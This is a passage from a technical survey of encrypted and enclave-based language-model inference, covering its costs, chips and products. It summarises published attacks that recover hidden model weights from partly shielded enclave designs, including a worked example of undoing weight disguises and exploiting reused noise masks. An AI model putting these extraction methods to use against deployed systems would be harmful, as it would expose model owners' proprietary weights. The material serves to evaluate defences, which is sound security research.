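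Key holders can ask for further evidence. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a processor is in a secure data center, or plan to accept only processors on an approved list. This makes it harder for attackers to use a machine in their own laboratory, but the owner then has to trust the data center's staff.

### Models that are only partly shielded

Some owners want to run a secret model on a customer's device, where the enclave may be too small or slow to run the whole model. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps the sensitive parts of a Llama-2 model in an enclave and runs the rest on a GPU, which makes it up to 4.7 times as fast as running everything in the enclave.

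Shielding only part of a model is weak protection because most private models start from a public one. An attacker can copy the exposed layers, substitute the public model's layers for the shielded ones, and train the result on a few of the private model's outputs. *TEESlice* (2024) tested this attack on several designs. Against Serdab, which shields some layers, the attack reached a relative accuracy of 4.10, compared with 4.57 when nothing was shielded.

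Other designs disguise the exposed weights by shuffling and rescaling them, and the enclave reverses the effect. *Game of Arrows* (2025) reports that these lightweight disguises leave the weights pointing in similar directions. Suppose a public model contains the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning changes the first to (3.1, 4). The owner multiplies it by 3 and hides the result, (9.3, 12), among the others. This vector is almost parallel to (3, 4) and almost perpendicular to (4, −3), so an attacker can match it to (3, 4). Dividing it by the ratio of its length to that of (3, 4), about 3.04, gives (3.06, 3.95), which is close to the secret (3.1, 4). *MirageNet* (2026) describes the same method of matching weights and undoing the disguise. *TEESlice* reports that an attacker can recover 95% of the hidden weights in ShadowNet, one of these designs.

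Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke another group of designs without using a public model or attacking the enclave. These systems mask the data they send to the GPU, as Slalom does, but save time by mixing a few stored masks instead of preparing a fresh one for every request. For example, if every mask is a multiple of (1, 3), the input (7, 5) might become (8, 8) or (9, 11). Three times the first number minus the second is 16 for the input and both masked versions, so the mask doesn't hide that combination. With enough requests, an attacker can work out which combinations stay unmasked and use them to find the secret order of the weights.

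The attack took about six minutes for one layer of Llama-3-8B, so all 32 layers would take about three hours. Saini and colleagues also showed that it works on models with 405 billion weights. A related attack defeats systems that hide test inputs among real ones to detect a GPU that returns false results. The GPU can identify the test inputs, compute their results correctly and falsify the results for the real inputs.

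Researchers continue to propose new ways to disguise a model's weights. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues) covers all the weights with a dense mask that is quick to compute. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) argues that existing schemes are either insecure or slow because they consult the enclave too often, and proposes its own scheme as a remedy. An attacker who breaks the enclave can recover the whole model under any of these designs, and several of them have exposed the whole model even with the enclave intact.

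### Enclaves now and cryptography later

Andreoletti and colleagues recommend that providers use enclaves today, add cryptography to reduce their reliance on hardware, and eventually move to homomorphic encryption. The main argument for starting with enclaves is their lower overhead. Protected GPUs are a few percent to about a fifth slower, while WIRED estimates that Bel-0 increases cost 600-fold. For most hospitals, the realistic alternative to an enclave is an ordinary service, where the host can read every record without needing to attack the system.

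Combining encryption with trusted hardware, as the middle stage does, can be as slow as encryption alone and as easy to compromise as the hardware alone. This is largely true of Bifrost, whose enclave holds the key to all the encrypted data. A hospital that trusts a processor's enclave could run the whole model on a confidential GPU at nearly full speed, so Bifrost makes sense mainly when the available accelerator has no protection of its own or the hospital doesn't trust it.

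The objection is weaker for Argos and Otak, because their hardware never holds the prompt. An attacker who breaks Argos's hardware must still get past the homomorphic encryption, and one who breaks a single type of enclave in Otak must still get past the secret sharing. However, Argos adds 3% to a homomorphic computation that is already very slow, and Otak still needs two servers that do not collude.

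Encryption and enclaves also face different risks over time. Stored ciphertexts remain exposed to future mathematical attacks. If an enclave erases its temporary keys after each request, an attacker normally has to break the enclave while it holds the record. But new attacks on enclaves have appeared every few months, and a hospital that sends records every day can't tell whether its host is already using one.

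## Accelerators, costs at frontier scale and products

Hospitals can replace enclaves with homomorphic encryption only if encrypted computation becomes much faster and cheaper. Its speed and cost depend on how quickly a chip can do the arithmetic and how much data the chip has to move.

### Transforms, keys and memory

The coefficients in a CKKS ciphertext can be more than 1,000 bits long, and processors handle only 32 or 64 bits at a time. The host therefore stores each coefficient as a set of remainders after division by several dozen small primes. With the primes 7 and 11, for example, 25 becomes (4, 3) and 3 becomes (3, 3). Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing by the same primes again leaves (5, 9), which represents 75. Each prime's calculation is separate, so a GPU can work on all of them at once.

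To multiply whole polynomials, the host uses the number-theoretic transform, a version of the fast Fourier transform for remainders. It evaluates both polynomials at chosen points, multiplies the values and converts the result back. Modulo 17, with the rule X² = −1, suitable points are 4 and 13, because the square of each is −1:

| Polynomial | Value at 4 | Value at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2X | 9 | 10 |
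| 3 + 5X | 6 | 0 |
| Product | 3 | 0 |

Converting back gives 10 + 11X, the correct product. For N = 65,536, multiplying term by term would take 4.3 billion multiplications per prime, while one transform takes about half a million.

Key switching, which follows every rotation and every product of two ciphertexts, also moves a lot of data. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the host extends the ciphertext to a larger set of primes, multiplies it by an evaluation key, and converts the result back to the original set. With the paper's bootstrapping settings, one evaluation key is about 124 megabytes, roughly five times the size of a full ciphertext, and an H100 needs at least 37 microseconds just to read it from memory. Converting between sets of primes also combines the remainders modulo each prime, so GPUs that hold different primes have to exchange data.

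The model's weights take up even more memory. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cerium* that the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B would fill 112 terabytes, because common packings repeat the same numbers many times. If a vector repeats after T entries, its encoded form has at most 2T distinct values, and Cerium stores each only once. This reduces the weights to 982 gigabytes without losing information. They still don't fit on one GPU, so Cerium loads each layer's weights from the host's main memory before it uses them.

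### Measured speeds on GPUs

*A Scalable Multi-GPU Framework for Encrypted Large-Model Inference* describes Cerium, whose first version took 134 seconds to process a prompt with Llama-3-8B in December 2025. The version presented at the SOSP conference in autumn 2026 takes 43 seconds for 128 tokens on eight B200 GPUs. On a single B200, Jayashankar and colleagues measured 241 seconds with encryption and 0.02 seconds without it, a factor of about 12,000.

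Much of Cerium's speed comes from merging small operations. A basic encrypted operation takes only 5 to 10 microseconds on a GPU, so starting thousands of them one by one wastes time. With Cerium's compiler, one bootstrapping takes 472 GPU programs, compared with 1,490 in an earlier hand-tuned library.

TurboFHE, from November 2026, also plans automatically how to divide the work among GPUs. You and colleagues report these times for Llama-3-8B with 128 encrypted tokens:

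| GPU | Integer operations per second | Memory bandwidth | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 41 trillion | 1.0 TB/s | 133.1 s | 35.5 s |
| A100 | 20 trillion | 2.0 TB/s | 156.7 s | 41.2 s |
| H100 | 34 trillion | 3.4 TB/s | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 120 trillion | 1.6 TB/s | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |

The RTX PRO 6000 is the fastest despite having less than half the H100's memory bandwidth, so integer arithmetic speed also matters once software has removed unnecessary memory traffic.

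Better software can also make an existing method much faster. On one A100, THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-base, and TurboFHE runs the same method in 24.6 seconds. With eight H100s, TurboFHE takes 4.9 seconds, which is close to the 3.4 seconds projected for FuseFSS. FuseFSS computes on secret shares with two GPUs and a dealer.

Adding GPUs helps only if the links between them are fast enough. In a test of bootstrapping with a fixed plan, four RTX 5090s were 1.54 times as fast as one, but eight were only 1.34 times as fast. Eight H100s, which had much faster links, were 2.01 times as fast as one H100.

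### Dedicated chips

Researchers have designed chips for homomorphic encryption, but the speeds of the best-known designs come from simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues found that eight B200 GPUs roughly matched the simulated CraterLake chip but took 2.3 times as long as ARK and 4.4 times as long as a system of eight Cinnamon chips. They also note that these designs follow a fixed schedule and cannot run models that exceed their memory, such as Llama-3-8B.

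Heracles is a working chip that Intel developed over five years under DPRIVE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA to speed up homomorphic encryption. The title of Intel's technical paper, cited in *WHET* (2026), describes a chip that applies one instruction to 8,192 numbers at once. The Stack reports that Heracles is around 5,000 times as fast as Intel's best CPUs.

In a live demonstration, the Heracles chip checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds on an Intel Xeon CPU, according to daily.dev. That is about 1,100 times faster, but the task was a lookup, which is far simpler than running a language model. The comparison also does not show that the chip would beat a GPU, since GPUs can also be much faster than CPUs. Kun reports that a recommendation model compiled with Google's software takes five minutes on one CPU thread and about half a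 second on a GPU, a 600-fold difference.

Intel's Heracles chip has 48 gigabytes of memory, barely enough to hold one user's 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for Bel-0, Belfort's encrypted chatbot. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept, and Intel has announced no plans to sell it.

Niobium, an American startup, sent its first chip design for manufacture with a 12-nanometer process, as Flaherty reports in *Niobium raises $5.5m as it tapes out homomorphic encryption chip*. Its next chip is still in development. In February, Evertiq (2026) reported that Niobium had a contract worth about $6.9 million with the design company SemiFive, and that Samsung would make the chip using an 8-nanometer process. Fabric Cryptography, Cornami and Optalysys are also developing accelerators.

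### The price of an encrypted token

Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar from an 8-billion-weight model, or $357 per million tokens. The current preview is far more expensive because it serves only one request at a time. GMI Cloud lists B200s from $4.00 per hour, so the preview's eight would cost $32 per hour. At 1.7 tokens per second, they produce 6,120 tokens per hour, at about $5,200 per million. At the same rental price, each GPU would have to produce about 15 times as many tokens as it does now to meet Belfort's estimate.

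Processing the prompt costs a similar amount per token. Bel-0 takes up to five seconds for a prompt of up to 128 tokens, which works out to about $350 per million tokens at full length. You et al. needed 94.5 seconds on one H100, which works out to about $410 per million tokens at GMI Cloud's starting list price of $2.00 per hour.

SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running an unencrypted 70-billion-weight model on B200s at $0.07 to $0.10 per million tokens. If encrypted cost grows in proportion to the number of weights, Belfort's estimate becomes $3,125 per million tokens for a model of that size, about 31,000 to 45,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis uses a large cloud operator's ownership costs and counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens.

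Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's article, gives a much lower factor of just over 600. Belfort's $357 would be about 600 times the price of a service that charged $0.60 per million tokens. A cost ratio therefore means little without the unencrypted price used to calculate it.

### Scaling to a frontier model

The leading closed models' sizes are secret, but the name of one large Qwen model in SvelteBench, a programming benchmark, indicates 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active for each token. The following calculation uses that size and makes five assumptions:

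1. An 8-billion-weight model costs $357 per million tokens at Bel-0's limit of 513 tokens, for both prompt and answer.
2. The cost grows in proportion to the number of active weights.
3. At 513 tokens, 10% of the cost comes from attending to earlier tokens, and this part grows in proportion to the length of the context.
4. The host keeps an encrypted KV cache, so it processes each token only once.
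5. Longer contexts need no additional bootstrapping or precision.

For an average context of n tokens, the price per million tokens is then

$357 × (active weights / 8 billion) × (0.9 + 0.1n/513).

| Request | Prompt and other input | Generated tokens | 8 billion weights | 95 billion active weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 128 | 100 | $0.08 | $0.89 |
| Summary of a long record | 8,000 | 500 | $5.25 | $62 |
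| Answer after long reasoning | 1,000 | 20,000 | $22 | $262 |
| Agent run | 150,000 | 50,000 | $1,460 | $17,300 |

The agent's context is 100,000 tokens long on average, so the third assumption largely determines its cost. The run on the larger model costs about $4,100 if attending to earlier tokens makes up 2% of the cost at 513 tokens, and about $33,700 if it makes up 20%. In Fan and colleagues' measurements of Llama-3-8B, attention took 13% of a layer's time for a 128-token prompt.

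Existing prices give another estimate of the cost of an agent run. In Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), a company that sells customized models reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost up to $6.40 per task on a legal benchmark. Multiplying this by WIRED's factor of 600 gives up to $3,840 per task.

The second assumption may be much too optimistic. The model is a mixture of experts, so, as with CipherGenome, the host must either learn which experts each token needs or run all of them. Running all of them would raise the price of the short summary from $0.89 to about $22.

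Long answers also take hours to generate, and adding GPUs does little to speed up a single answer. At Bel-0's speed, 20,000 tokens take 3.3 hours and 50,000 take more than eight hours, even with the smaller model and assuming the longer context causes no slowdown.

Memory is another obstacle. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers per token in its KV cache, enough to fill two ciphertexts. Each ciphertext takes 25 megabytes, so the cache for 100,000 tokens would need about 5 terabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes unencrypted. Storing the ciphertexts at lower levels would reduce their size.

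### Multiparty traffic and proofs at the same scale

FuseFSS, which computes on secret shares, used 2.5 gigabytes of preparation material per token with Llama-3.1-8B. Its matrix products with public weights need no communication, so the material grows roughly with the number of layers times their width. That product is five times as large for a 70-billion-weight Llama, which has 80 layers of width 8,192. The larger model would need about 12.5 gigabytes per token, or 250 terabytes for 20,000 reasoning tokens. Sending that over an 8-gigabit-per-second link would take almost three days.

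The servers would also have to exchange messages for every token. With 93 rounds per layer and a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds, 80 layers add 3.7 seconds of delay per token, or nearly 21 hours for the whole answer. Neither figure includes the extra work attention requires as the context grows.

It is reasonable to scale proving time by active weights, since the host can read the data and see which experts the model used. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one pass of Llama-2-7B, so one pass with 95 billion active weights would take about 88 minutes on the same GPU, if it had enough memory. Proving 20,000 passes one after another would take more than three years. Proving a single pass over the finished text would avoid this, but zkGPT needed 532 gigabytes of memory for 256 tokens with GPT-2, a far smaller model. For an agent run, the host would also need to show that it recorded the results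 from outside tools correctly, which a proof of the model's computation doesn't cover.

### Belfort's plans and reasons for doubt

For 2027, Belfort plans a production release that serves several users at once, as well as Bel-1, a model designed for encrypted computation. Its next two generations, Bel-1 and Bel-2, target models with 27 and 70 billion weights. According to De Poorter, dedicated hardware will follow, aimed at making encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. These are a vendor's goals. Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025) reports that Belfort has already launched a first hardware accelerator, and CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists an EU-funded project to develop a Belfort chip.

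The 2029 target is easier to reach than matching ordinary cloud prices, because organizations often leave their own hardware idle. Renting one B200 full time costs about $35,000 a year. At Belfort's estimated price, the same money would buy 98 million encrypted tokens, or about 270,000 a day. A hospital that needed fewer would save money with the encrypted service, but an 8-billion-weight model can run on a much cheaper GPU, which would lower the break-even point.

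Sharing a GPU among users may also be difficult. Four users' evaluation keys would take up about all of a B200's memory. Employees of one hospital could share a key, but unrelated customers could not safely share one. Jayashankar and colleagues expect batching requests to improve GPU use, but warn that it requires careful management of large amounts of memory.

The price of ordinary inference is falling as well. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Encrypted services can benefit from some of this progress by switching to smaller models that perform equally well. Savings from number formats or chips that suit only unencrypted models would widen the price gap between encrypted and ordinary inference.

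Before Bel-0's release, Al Badawi and colleagues concluded that encrypted inference was algorithmically feasible but impractical for many applications where a person waits for the answer. Lim and colleagues likewise described existing systems as far from practical deployment. Bel-0 is much faster than the systems they reviewed but, at two tokens per second, still too slow for most conversations. Le Fil IA reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green considers it a real advance, though mainly for its promise. Some of the answers WIRED's reporter received from Bel-0 were partly or completely wrong, which may be due to the small model as much as the encryption.

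### What is in use

Apple already uses homomorphic encryption in consumer products, but for lookups instead of text generation. Most encrypted or provable language models are still demonstrations:

| Offering | What runs | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Enhanced Visual Search | Landmark search with encrypted photo embeddings | One embedding per possible landmark | Product |
| Google, HEIR | Compiler with four example models | Up to a 10-layer network | Open-source tool; the models are demonstrations |
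| Zama, Concrete | Compiler for TFHE programs | Small models | Software product |
| Duality, POLARIS | BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini | Roughly 4 and 11 million weights | Demonstration |
| Niobium, the Fog | Encrypted searches and small classifiers | Lists of up to a million names | Pilot for developers |
| Belfort, Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 513 tokens | Demonstration |
| Lagrange, DeepProve | Proofs of GPT-2 Small | About 103 seconds per proof | Demonstration |
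| Polyhedra, zkPyTorch | Proofs of Llama-3-8B | Reportedly 150 seconds per token | Demonstration |

Apple also uses encrypted lookups to identify callers. The phone can check a number against a server's database without revealing the number.

Running time grows quickly across Google's four examples, even though the models are small. On one CPU thread, the credit card fraud detector takes 2 seconds, a detector of unusual network traffic 30 seconds, the recommendation model 5 minutes, and a network that recognizes a spoken keyword 20 minutes. Kun says the three larger examples need 60 to 90 gibibytes of memory. Developers still have to prepare a trained model for the compiler by hand, and they need expertise in homomorphic encryption to balance precision against speed.

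The Fog is Niobium's cloud service for encrypted computation. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) described its possible use for private prompts, but the applications that Niobium (2026) published in October are much smaller. One classifies handwritten digits, and another checks whether an encrypted name is on a list, optionally matching names that sound alike. For its own version of the fraud detector, Niobium retrained the network so that its activations stay within the range of a degree-5 polynomial. The tiny language model described earlier, *fhe-llm-demo*, also runs on the Fog and finishes well within the service's one-hour job limit.

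Belfort also sells tools for smaller tasks on encrypted data. In October 2026 it released EML, software that runs customers' own models on encrypted data. With Smals, a Belgian organization that provides IT services to public bodies, it demonstrated a way to replace patients' identifiers with pseudonyms while keeping both encrypted. Belfort says it works with Google, LG, Swift and NATO, among others, but its launch announcement includes no example of any of them using an encrypted language model in production.
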